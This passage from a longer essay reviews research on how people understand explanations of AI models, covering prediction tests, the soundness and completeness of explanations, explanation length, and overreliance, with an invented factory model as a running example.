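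*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study to use the prediction test, tested what people can learn about an algorithm by watching it, without an explanation. Each of 1,250 people in the United States had to spend at least a minute studying a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, predicting which post the algorithm would rank higher and finding out after each pair whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, on which random guessing would score 50%.

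The researchers' theory is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three criteria:

- **Available:** the concept behind it comes readily to mind.
- **Compact:** it forms a single idea.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. (This has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values, the more common meaning of "alignment".)

They chose algorithms to meet or fail each criterion. Five of the 25 show the idea.

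| Posts ranked by | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|
| Number of likes | none |
| Writing quality, as scored by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o | none |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | available |
| Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | compact |
| Number of likes, with some posts' ranks swapped at random | aligned |

Average accuracy was 85% for the algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the rest. The worst algorithm that met all three scored 79.6%, and the best of the others scored 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the criteria did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

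People could predict a ranker built on GPT-4o better than one that does a single division because they only had to reach the same answer, not reproduce the calculation. They could use their own judgement for that. Most people notice whether a post is well written as they read it, and GPT-4o's scores mostly agreed with them, but hardly anyone pays attention to the punctuation of a post about an election. Using GPT-4o did not in itself make a ranker easier to predict. It also powered a ranker that favoured posts about time, which people predicted correctly in only slightly more than 60% of cases. Although time is a familiar concept, nobody expects a political feed to be sorted by it.

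With this kind of understanding, I predict a model's behavior by asking what I would do, so I will be right when it behaves like me but miss mistakes that I wouldn't make. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting errors often requires some knowledge of a system's internals.

The "if and only if" is also stronger than the evidence. Every practice and test pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so there were no close calls. The researchers themselves judged whether each algorithm met each criterion, and they treated each criterion as yes-or-no. In an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted a ranker based on likes divided by views clearly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. Many participants were using other cues that happened to agree with the ranker, and accuracy fell when the researchers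 chose posts for which those cues did not work. The researchers then left this ranker out of the final study, partly because an algorithm with two features was a borderline case. That is reasonable, but it means the gap between 61.6% and 79.6% partly reflects a choice of clear-cut examples. I think the result is good evidence that people predict much better when all three criteria hold, but weaker evidence that they fail whenever one is missing.

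The same cues explain why prediction and description gave different results. Participants also had to describe the algorithm, and the researchers graded how well each description matched the real one. People with a complete match predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly, compared with an average of 55% for people with no match. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a strong or complete match. Of these, 125 had seen an algorithm that met all three criteria, and they made up about half of the people shown such an algorithm. Many of the other participants predicted well with a wrong idea of how the algorithm worked. In the test pairs, the post with more likes always had more replies, retweets and views, so a person who believed that the feed ranked posts by replies could get a perfect score. Two people assigned to a ranker that counted first-person pronouns predicted almost perfectly by marking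 down posts that were 15 to 17 days old.

A wrong idea like this predicts correctly as long as the cues occur together. Someone who thinks a feed ranks by replies, when it actually ranks by likes, will be wrong about where it places a post with hundreds of angry replies and few likes. A prediction test therefore needs some cases where the likely wrong ideas and the right one lead to different predictions. For the factory, that would mean asking about a new-supplier part made on the day shift.

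Participants saw only ranked posts and feedback, so the study shows what people can learn from examples, not what an explanation would add. But people who had worked out the right rule rarely had trouble applying it, so telling participants that posts with a higher share of commas rank higher would probably have made the comma ranker much easier to predict. The rule was simple, but people hadn't thought of it. An explanation would help less with a ranker that uses likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views, because the reader would still have to do the arithmetic for every post, and no explanation can help anyone predict random swaps.

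### What people believe before anyone explains

People who have no explanation of how a system works make up their own. Researchers call these informal and often incomplete beliefs folk theories. Some are about the mechanism, such as the belief that a feed favours posts with many likes, while others are about motives, such as the belief that a company shows people whatever it wants them to see. A theory about motives can help someone decide whether to leave a platform, but it is of little use in predicting which of two posts will appear first.

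Participants in the feed study relied heavily on what they already believed about social media. Among those whose algorithm did not use likes, replies, retweets or views, 44% thought it did. Participants also commonly believed that the time of posting mattered. Slightly more than half of all participants settled on a single feature.

When practice questions contradicted a theory, some people added to it instead of dropping it. One participant started with the time of posting, got a few pairs wrong, and added replies, retweets and likes. These participants rarely specified how the features combined. Some combination of the features would fit almost any ranking, so a theory of this kind is hard to disprove but predicts very little.

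Readers of a global explanation probably already have a theory of how the model decides. If users of a feed wrongly assume that likes matter, the explanation should say that they don't, even though a complete description of the algorithm would have no reason to mention likes.

### Showing people the whole model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people how a model works, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The main experiments varied whether the model used all eight facts or only the floor area and number of bathrooms, and whether participants could see its weights. On ordinary apartments, the models' rounded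 predictions were identical.

The model was linear, meaning it multiplied each fact by a weight and added the results to a fixed amount. The weights are therefore a complete and exact global explanation. In the two-feature model, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000.

In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction for each new apartment before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights made the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model, a complete explanation of how it worked, made the largest errors of the four groups, larger than those of people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. They suggest that the amount of information overwhelmed people. The eight-feature model also gave the total number of rooms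 a negative weight, which may have confused people.

A different problem appeared when the model was badly wrong. One of the apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price, almost as much as the entire floor area. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though they could have used the weight for bathrooms to spot the error and correct for it.

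This happened in every one of the four experiments except the third, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message on some screens pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't essentially disappeared. Apparently the weights had drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

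Seeing the two weights helped people predict the model but made them worse at catching its mistakes, so these are different abilities. It also didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though following it exactly would have given better estimates than their own adjustments did. A team that wants an explanation to help people notice errors has to test for that directly, because a good score on the prediction test doesn't guarantee it.

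### A global explanation against a local one

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations of small decision trees that classified patients as having a high or low risk of coronary heart disease. The local explanation described the branch of the tree that one patient's case had followed. The global explanation listed every rule that led to a high risk and identified the one that applied to the patient. After reading each explanation, participants marked the features they thought were important to the model. The error score is the share of features they marked wrongly. The researchers analysed the answers of 49 people, each of whom saw every type of explanation.

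| Explanation | Error in choosing features | Self-rated understanding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local, easier tree | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Local, harder tree | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Global, easier tree | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Global, harder tree | 0.30 | 0.74 |

People made more than twice as many errors with the global explanations and did not notice. They rated themselves highest on the explanation with the most errors, although the differences in self-ratings were not significant.

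The scores don't show that people learn less about a model from a global explanation than from a local one, because the two kinds of explanation had different answer keys. The correct features were only those on one branch of the tree after a local explanation, but all the features in the tree after a global one. Readers of the global explanation therefore had more to remember and more to get wrong, while readers of the local one could get full marks without knowing anything about the other branches. It would have been fairer to ask everyone to predict the risk of new patients, but the researchers did not do this.

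The wording caused some of the errors. The harder explanations used "even if" to introduce facts that seemed to point the other way, such as saying that a patient is at high risk because of weight and drinking, even if not a heavy smoker. The tree does check whether the patient smokes, but about half or more of the participants left out features that followed "even if", understandably, since the phrase suggests that smoking made no difference. Participants also confused the different cholesterol measures, which a reader with medical training might not do. Most participants were under 30 and none were recruited as patients, so the error rates may not apply in a clinic.

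### Taking one case for the rule

In the heart-disease study, people rated their own understanding of how the model would behave for *another* patient. Those who had read about a single branch of the tree were about as confident as those who had read all the high-risk rules, even though one branch contains almost no information about patients who follow a different one.

Chromik and colleagues asked six of their participants to think aloud, and saw how people arrive at this kind of confidence. One soon decided that credit history affected the predicted risk regardless of anything else, then found a loan request that contradicted this. Some participants built general rules from two or three facts, such as self-employed people in rural areas being a high risk, and missed the role of another feature. They understood the individual explanations but struggled to judge how typical each one was.

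Generalising from one case can work. In the apartment model, a bathroom adds $350,000 to every apartment, so a person who has seen its effect on one apartment knows its effect on all of them. Generalising can fail when features interact, as they do in the factory's model. A local explanation looks much the same for either kind of model, so the reader cannot tell whether it is safe to generalise.

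People also read too much into global explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it could not, and they could answer "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, feature importance does not show direction, so "cannot infer" was the right answer to a statement that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

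People best understood feature importance and charts of how the prediction for one person changes with two features, but these two kinds of explanation also misled them most. People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. People can therefore do well on an ordinary comprehension test of an easy-to-read explanation and still form false beliefs about the model from it.

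In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that a disclaimer is enough to prevent misunderstanding, for example a note that an explanation applies to one patient and does not show which factor matters most in general. No explanation can list everything it leaves out, a long list would overwhelm the reader, and a warning against a wrong conclusion does not supply the right one. They propose adding a second explanation that fills the gap readers are most likely to fill wrongly. For instance, a statement that location matters most to predicted house prices overall could come with an explanation showing that size mattered more for a particular house. They have not yet tested this on users, and the apartment experiments are a reason for caution because a second explanation gives users more to read.

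Testing for the problem is easier than fixing it. A team that tries out an explanation on users can include a few questions the explanation doesn't answer and count how many users answer them anyway.

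## Truth, coverage and length in an explanation

A writer can give people less detail about a model by simplifying until some statements are no longer quite true, leaving part of the model out, or saying the same thing in fewer words. Researchers who compare "levels of detail" often change all three at once, so it's hard to tell which change made the difference. The factory's model is small enough for a writer to change them one at a time.

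| Explanation | Length | Flags it wrongly predicts | Flags it accounts for (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It flags parts if the oven was hot and the air was humid." | 13 words | 0 | 150 |
| "It flags parts if the oven was hot and the air was humid, or if the supplier was new." | 19 words | 30 | 250 |
| "It flags parts if the oven was hot and the air was humid, or if the supplier was new and the oven was not hot." | 25 words | 0 | 250 |
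| A list of all eight kinds of part, with the output for each | 8 lines | 0 | 250 |

The 25-word sentence is the full rule. Without its last six words it becomes the 19-word sentence, which still accounts for every flag but is wrong about 30 parts, so it is less sound. The 13-word sentence is entirely true but omits the new supplier, so it is less complete. The list has the same content as the full rule and only takes longer to read. (The sentences differ in length too, but anyone can pad a short one without changing what it claims.)

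A fidelity score combines these failings into one number. The 19-word sentence matches the model on 970 parts and the 13-word sentence on 900, so a team that chose by fidelity would pick the 19-word sentence, even though it contains a mistake. That would be the right choice for a manager who needs to know when to call the supplier.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) takes the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic. It glosses soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth", meaning every part of the system's workings. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) instead uses "completeness" to mean how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. One of its measures is the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. The 13-word sentence would score 15% on that measure,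 because it applies to 150 of the 1,000 parts.

Sokol and Flach also distinguish between an explanation that is too long and one that is too hard for its reader. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis can be brief and still baffle a patient if it refers to biological processes instead of symptoms.

### One music recommender, four explanations

Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations for a two-stage music recommender. A participant first named five artists, and the system searched about 200,000 Last.fm users for the 15 with the most similar taste. It picked 20 artists from those users' favourites. Then 100 decision trees voted on 500 songs by these artists, using features such as tempo and loudness, and the system recommended the eight songs with the most certain votes.

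The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to their playlist with paper explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. Everyone had a list of the features the system could use, and the other sheets they had depended on their group.

| Group | People | "Why this song" sheet | Similar listeners shown | How certain the system was | Chart of the whole process |
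|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | the 100 trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium on both | 5 | one tree | 10 | yes | no |
| Sound, less complete | 4 | the 100 trees | 5 | no | no |
| Complete, less sound | 4 | one split | 15 | yes | yes |

Soundness varied only on the "Why this song" sheet. In the most sound version, the researchers explained that the system used 100 decision trees and showed four of them. The medium version showed a single tree that stood in for all 100. The least sound version showed a tree with only one question, so it might explain a recommendation by the song's loudness alone. The researchers raised completeness by adding kinds of information and showing more of the similar listeners.

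The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group given sound and complete explanations, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the sound and complete explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

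People in the two high-completeness groups made an average of 5.5 correct mentions of features the system used and 4.6 incorrect mentions of features it didn't use. In the other two groups, the averages were 4.3 and 6.3. So even in the better-informed groups, almost half of the mentions were wrong. Every participant at some point credited the system with information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although the list of features was complete. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer considered lyrics, then read it again and concluded "probably not". Giving people a complete list of the features a model uses evidently does little to stop them from assuming it uses others.

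People given the highly sound explanations made about twice as many remarks that revealed a gap in their knowledge, such as a doubt or a request for more detail (7.0 per person, against 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues treat this as a drawback. It may be partly a benefit, since people often overestimate how well they understand a model, and the group with the best scores was one of the two that had these explanations.

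Very unsound explanations lost people's trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from the group given complete but less sound explanations. One participant could not understand why the sheet "keeps going back to" loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. People in this group rightly suspected that their explanations were inaccurate, but they also wrongly thought important information was missing. Participants in general hardly distinguished the two faults, and their ratings for accuracy and coverage differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale.

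The chart of the whole process was the nearest thing to a global explanation in the study. Only the eight people in the high-completeness groups had it, and they seldom consulted it. Half of those who did refer to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet, but that was at most four people. Participants looked at the "Why this song" sheet for almost every song, but it was the only sheet that changed during the session, so they may have ignored the chart simply because they had already seen it.

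### Whether completeness matters more than soundness

The usual summary of this study, including in its abstract, is that completeness matters more than soundness. The fairest check, comparing groups that differed in only one of the two, supports that ordering. When the explanations stayed highly sound but became less complete, scores fell from the best to among the worst. When they stayed highly complete but became less sound, scores fell only to the second-highest average.

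But each comparison involves eight people, four in each group, so one unusually observant listener can change a group's average a lot. Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative and report no significance tests.

The two changes also differed in extent. Soundness varied on only one sheet, and even the less sound group had an accurate account of how the system chose artists. Completeness varied in several ways at once. There's no common unit for judging whether removing a chart is a bigger change than replacing 100 trees with one question.

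The scoring also makes the groups harder to compare. Participants earned points for describing the process, which the chart set out, so the high-completeness groups had more of the answers in front of them. Participants lost a point for saying that the system followed a single path through one decision tree. The medium group's sheet showed a single tree, so people in that group could lose a point for accurately repeating their explanation.

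Participants in the music study also didn't have to predict what the system would recommend. Their scores measured structural understanding, which may be why the results seem to conflict with the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where the people who saw all eight weights predicted worst. Information that helps someone describe a system can be too much to use when working out what it will do. The music study was also unusually favourable to long explanations, because sessions lasted up to two hours and a researcher asked about the system after every song.

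People who had precise details of one step and no overview did badly, so a team should probably be slow to cut the overview to make room for precision. Kulesza and colleagues go further and would reduce soundness but keep completeness if users find a full explanation not worth the effort. They did not test the most obvious compromise, which is to show the single surrogate tree with the full chart. In later work on helping people correct a system, they call for explanations that are sound and complete but do not overwhelm the reader.

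### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length and complexity of explanations without changing their truth or coverage. Participants had to work out which meals or medicines an imaginary computer system would recommend to aliens. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of rules, one per line, such as a rule that a grumpy alien on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. The rules were always correct and always covered the system's whole logic.

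The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of items each line recommended (2 or 5), how often the same conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader must work out before applying a rule. In the factory, "steamy" could mean "the oven was hot and the air was humid", and a rule could then flag steamy parts. The table shows how much extra time people who answered correctly needed for each addition.

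| Addition to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added less than 10. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. (The text reports that the effect of length was significant only for meals, while the results table suggests medicines, but the estimates are similar.) By these figures, three new concepts took a reader about twice as long as eight more lines of plain rules. Word count is therefore a poor measure of how demanding an explanation is, particularly one full of terms such as "similarity score".

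People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules defined a term for it and then used that term. Readers have to look up a defined term on another line. The result might be different for a term that people use every day. Each question in the experiment was about a different alien, so participants could not get used to the vocabulary, whereas a factory manager would soon know what "steamy" meant.

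None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on errors. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the extra difficulty made people slower instead. They would expect mistakes under a time limit. They excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited, so the results apply to readers who could already follow such rules.

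The task affected accuracy more than the form of the explanation did. People were slower and less accurate at deciding whether changing one fact would change the answer than at working out a recommendation. Someone who wants to know what would have happened in drier air has the harder task and may need a simpler explanation.

### Three levels in one product

In *Is More Always Better?* (2022), Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues gave the same people explanations at three levels of detail. Their system recommends Twitter posts to researchers by comparing the posts with interests it finds in the researchers' publications. The basic explanation highlighted the matching interest in the post and gave a similarity score. The intermediate one was a coloured grid showing how similar each of the person's interests was to each keyword in the post. The advanced one set out the steps of the algorithm with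 example values.

The 31 participants rated every explanation on seven qualities, including trust and satisfaction, and answered questions about themselves. People who enjoy thinking hard were the least satisfied with the advanced explanation, though the researchers had expected them to like it. This group wrote 12 of the 15 critical comments about it. Some couldn't read the small print, and some complained that it was "just about the algorithm" and did not change from one post to the next.

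That complaint is more about scope than about detail. The basic and intermediate explanations were local, while the advanced one explained how the system handles any post, using made-up numbers. People who explored it hoping to learn about their own recommendations were disappointed. Soundness also rose with each level, and completeness rose at the advanced level, so the study can't separate the effects of soundness, completeness, scope and small print.

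The evidence for differences between users was not very strong. Trust rose with each level of explanation among people who had little experience with charts, while those with more experience trusted the intermediate explanation most. People who were reluctant to try new technology found the advanced explanation least useful for judging recommendations. Those who knew about AI said they got through the two simpler explanations more efficiently. But Chatti and colleagues tested six personal traits against seven qualities, and about two of those 42 combinations would look significant by chance. They found six, all of which only just passed the usual threshold, and did not mention correcting for the number of tests. The ratings were self-reports, so they show what people liked rather than what they understood.

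The written comments are more consistent. Of the 26 people who commented on having several levels, 23 found the choice helpful, and nine thought the advanced level might be too much for an ordinary user. One wanted more detail "when something goes wrong". *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a similar finding, that a moderately detailed explanation increased people's trust when the system's decision had violated their expectations, but explanations made little difference when it had not. On this evidence, the same person may want different amounts of detail at different times, which a personality questionnaire would not reveal.

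### Why people prize complete explanations

People tend to like explanations that seem complete, whether or not they are about computers. In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) reports that explanations readers rated as more complex also got higher ratings for quality (a correlation of 0.49), although the researchers had expected readers to prefer simpler ones. Explanations that seemed more incomplete got lower quality ratings, and this correlation was stronger (−0.65).

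Those explanations differed in many ways, so Zemla's team also ran a controlled experiment. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, people preferred an explanation with two causes to one with either cause alone. One proposed reason is that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

Other experiments have found a preference for simplicity. When Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain the symptoms of imaginary alien diseases, they generally favoured simpler explanations but switched to more complex ones when they learned these were more probable. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, try to reconcile the two results by proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. If they are right, a one-sentence account of a bank's credit model may dissatisfy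 people simply because they assume the model is complicated.

Complete explanations of events may not exist. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought the idea was self-defeating, because an event has infinitely many aspects. But a model is finite, and the eight-line list covers everything the factory's model can do. Readers can't check coverage unless they already know the model, though, so they have to judge by how complete the explanation feels.

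In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani studied where that feeling comes from. They asked people to rate explanations of invented events from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Some explanations described a chain of three events, each causing the next. For instance, releasing a valve makes a device engage a pump, and engaging the pump makes the device narrow an opening. Others gave two separate causes of one event, or one cause with two separate effects.

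| Explanation | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three events | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Two causes, one effect | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| One cause, two effects | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| One cause, one effect | 2.71 | not tested |

The three longer kinds of explanation each contain two causal statements, so the amount of content does not explain why the chain seemed more complete. Korman and Khemlani theorize that people judge an explanation complete when they can picture it as one connected possibility, and that separate causes leave them with two possibilities.

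Participants in these experiments did not judge explanations of AI models, but the results raise a worrying possibility. A ranking of features lists separate causes, so it may seem incomplete even when it covers every input. A short causal story such as "heat and humidity raise a part's risk score, and a high score triggers a flag" may seem complete although it omits the supplier. A team that asks users whether an explanation feels complete could therefore choose the one that omits more.

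### Detail that adds nothing

A longer explanation can also be technically more complete without telling the reader anything new. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, worked with a system that reasons step by step from known facts to conclusions, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. They removed different kinds of steps from its explanations and asked people to compare a shorter version with a longer one. After excluding careless answers, they had ratings from 111 members of the public, and five people with a defence background also took part.

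People usually preferred the longer version. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, they rated it significantly higher on all five questions, including whether the explanation was satisfying and trustworthy. They especially liked seeing the rules that connect facts to a conclusion. One of the defence experts noted that "illegal fishing activities", as legally defined, need not involve any fish, so the conclusion made no sense without the definition.

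The preference disappeared when the extra material was repetition or common sense. The longest version restated known facts and spelled out trivial logical steps, and 65% of people who compared it with a slightly shorter one found no additional information. In a prediction of a heatwave, for example, the system included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, a step that the system's reasoning requires but a reader doesn't need to see.

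Developers who generate explanations automatically from a system's own steps are likely to produce a lot of material that they can cut without the reader losing anything useful, although a strict measure of completeness would count every cut as a loss. Blom and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred, not how people used them, so their results don't show whether the longer explanations led to better decisions.

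### Wider coverage and longer text in newer experiments

A small addition can greatly improve an explanation's coverage. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (April 2026) compares two kinds of counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. A hypothetical loan applicant might learn from a single-point version that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of $40,000. An interval version would give a range of incomes that lead to approval. The paper reports that only the interval version significantly improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, compared with no explanation. This fits the idea that a few more words are worth reading if they cover many more cases, but it doesn't prove that intervals are better than points, because one version can pass a significance test and the other narrowly miss it.

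Extra length alone can do harm. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from language models and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in all. Others had a short explanation, typically of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115.

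The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These were explanations of single answers, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the result concerns how readers respond to explanations. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports that when a medical model was wrong, people's confidence in it also tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

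*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that after a student had been confused, each additional 100 words in the AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even among replies of the same length. The study did not vary length experimentally, and a tutor may write more when a student is badly stuck, so shorter replies might not have helped.

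When asked how much detail they want, people tend to request a medium amount. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), six of eight specialists who score sleep recordings chose "medium", two chose "detailed" and nobody chose "brief". In a survey of 58 software users, *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025), people preferred moderately detailed explanations in short text, and how well they knew an app made no difference to how much detail they wanted. But "medium" is an easy answer to give, and a writer can't use it to decide whether to include the supplier.

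People may also ask for more detail than they read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. In *Less or More* (2025), which looked at explanations on very small screens, 24 participants liked the comprehensive detail of long explanations, but 30 complained that there was too much text, and 28 wanted more control over the length.

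## Fitting an explanation into a working day

People can ask for detail and then not read it without being inconsistent, because asking takes a moment while reading takes time away from something else. *First Steps in Programming* (Blackwell, 2002) describes this kind of choice with the attention investment model, which Blackwell developed to explain why people often do a job by hand when they could program a computer or video recorder to do it for them.

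In the model, every job takes attention. People can invest attention now in the hope of needing less later, but they risk saving none or creating extra work. For example, a writer who has misspelled a word throughout a document can correct each instance or set up a search-and-replace command. The command takes more thought and may change words it shouldn't, so it is a poor investment in a short document and probably a good one in a long one. Finding out how long the document is also takes attention.

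Blackwell's model is about programming, but it extends fairly well to explanations. Kulesza and colleagues also considered whether their music listeners found explanations worth the effort. A reader gives an explanation attention now, hoping to make quicker or better decisions later, and may get nothing. The reader also has to decide whether to read it before knowing what is in it, so people can sensibly skip an explanation that would have helped them. A button labelled "Why humid days bring more flags" gives them a better idea of what they would learn than one labelled "More information".

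### Ten minutes once or thirty seconds a hundred times

Suppose an inspector at the factory handles 100 flagged parts a day. The company could explain the model in a ten-minute lesson during training, or it could add an explanation to every part that takes 30 seconds to read. (These numbers are invented, like the factory.)

| Period | Ten-minute lesson | Thirty seconds per part |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
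| First week (5 days) | 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| First year (220 days) | 10 minutes | 183 hours 20 minutes |

The explanations on the parts have taken more time than the lesson by the 21st part. The two also pay off differently. Let $b$ be the average time an explanation saves on each part, including time saved by avoiding mistakes, and let $n$ be the number of parts. The lesson is worthwhile if

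$$n \times b > 10 \text{ minutes}$$

while the explanation on every part is worthwhile only if

$$b > 30 \text{ seconds}$$

Over 22,000 parts in a year, the lesson makes up for the time it takes if it saves 0.03 seconds per part. The other explanation has to save more than 30 seconds per part on average, however many parts there are.

Suppose that five of the 100 flags are wrong, and that reading every explanation lets the inspector catch two of them that would otherwise have slipped through. That works out to 25 minutes of reading for each mistake caught, which is worthwhile if a mistake means scrapping an expensive part, but not if a colleague would have fixed it in five minutes. If the inspector reads the explanations only for the ten parts that look odd, and one of those two wrong flags is among them, the reading time per mistake caught falls to five minutes.

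The table somewhat overstates the lesson's advantage because the inspector may forget it. But even repeating the lesson every month would take only two hours a year. A bigger problem is that the lesson saves no time if the inspector can't apply it, and a lesson on the whole model may not explain why the model flagged the part on the bench. People also don't always learn what an explanation contains, as the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed.

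### When checking is worth the effort

Experiments with mazes provide good evidence that people do weigh this effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in a pilot. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

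Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected an effect in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in large mazes, where following the path was much easier than finding the way out alone.

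Another group got the path in words, such as "left, up, right, up", and had to trace it through the maze themselves. This version contained the same information as the highlighting but did no better than giving no explanation. In a third version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

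All of these explanations were local and, unusually, readers could check them completely. Knowing that age added two percentage points to a patient's predicted risk, for example, doesn't show whether the prediction is right. A global explanation is usually even less help in checking a single answer, but it can help people choose which answers to check. If they know that the AI often fails on mazes with long routes, they can check those answers. The maze experiments could not have shown this benefit, because Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's mistakes over short, medium and long routes so that nobody would notice a pattern.

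Time pressure can change which design works best. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people AI advice before they made a decision with showing it after they had made a first attempt. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster when the advice came first. Overreliance on advice that came second rose marginally under pressure, although this may depend on how rushed people were at each stage. The experiments didn't vary the length of explanations, so they don't show what length suits a busy reader, but they do suggest that a team should test explanations at the pace people actually work.

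### Clinicians with twenty minutes per patient

Primary care appointments in the United States last 20 minutes on average. Jacobs, He and colleagues asked 14 clinicians about prototypes of a tool that helps them choose an antidepressant (*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, 2021). The first prototype predicted, among other things, how likely a patient was to drop out of treatment. A chart showed which items in the patient's medical record had contributed to the prediction.

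Ten clinicians discussed this version in 30-minute sessions. To the researchers' surprise, the clinicians rarely asked whether they could trust the tool. When the researchers raised the question, the clinicians said they wouldn't have time to judge this during an appointment. They expected to decide once, based on clinical trials or their colleagues' use of the tool. They also saw little use for the chart. One said the features felt "a little random" and wasn't sure how they would affect what to do next.

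The researchers replaced the chart with a link, labelled "how dropout is calculated", to a page on how they had validated the model. They also added a graph of the predictions for all patients, because one patient's score was hard to interpret on its own. Both changes shifted the tool from explaining individual predictions to describing the model in general. The clinicians could ignore the validation page until they wanted it.

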